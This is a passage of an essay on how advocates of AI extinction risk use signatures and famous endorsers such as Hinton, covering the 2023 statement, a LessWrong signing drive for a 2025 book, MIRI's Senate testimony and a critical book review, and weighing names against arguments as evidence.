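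Some rationalists still objected when supporters of the 2025 book collected names on LessWrong. In the discussion of *We Support If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, one reader said that "support" was unclear and that people should write "agree" if they agreed. The reader thought the wording was fine for building a political coalition, but didn't want LessWrong to become a place for that. The objection is a good one, because the change would have made the signatures more informative, though fewer people would have signed.

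Advocates contradict themselves when they offer names as proof. The 2023 press release says that its coalition was "establishing" extinction from AI as one of the world's most important problems, but signatures cannot establish that. Advocates would also be inconsistent if they counted Hinton's opinion as evidence of the danger but dismissed LeCun's on the grounds that only arguments matter. The press release did, however, mention that leaders from Meta, where LeCun worked, had not signed, and Alexander quoted sceptics at length.

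MIRI's Malo Bourgon used a famous name in a more defensible way. In a statement to the US Senate, he introduced Hinton as one of deep learning's "three godfathers" and then quoted Hinton's reason for worrying, which is that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. A senator unimpressed by the title could still test that reason by looking for counterexamples.

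Advocates believe that well-known names help their cause. *Today might be my last birthday* lists the 2023 statement, the endorsements on the book and Hinton's Nobel Prize among the things that make it much easier to get people's attention. But attention can also lead to disappointment. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes being excited about the book because Yudkowsky had founded the field and worked in it for over 20 years. The reviewer expected him to explain clearly why experts were so concerned, but found the book vague and poorly written.
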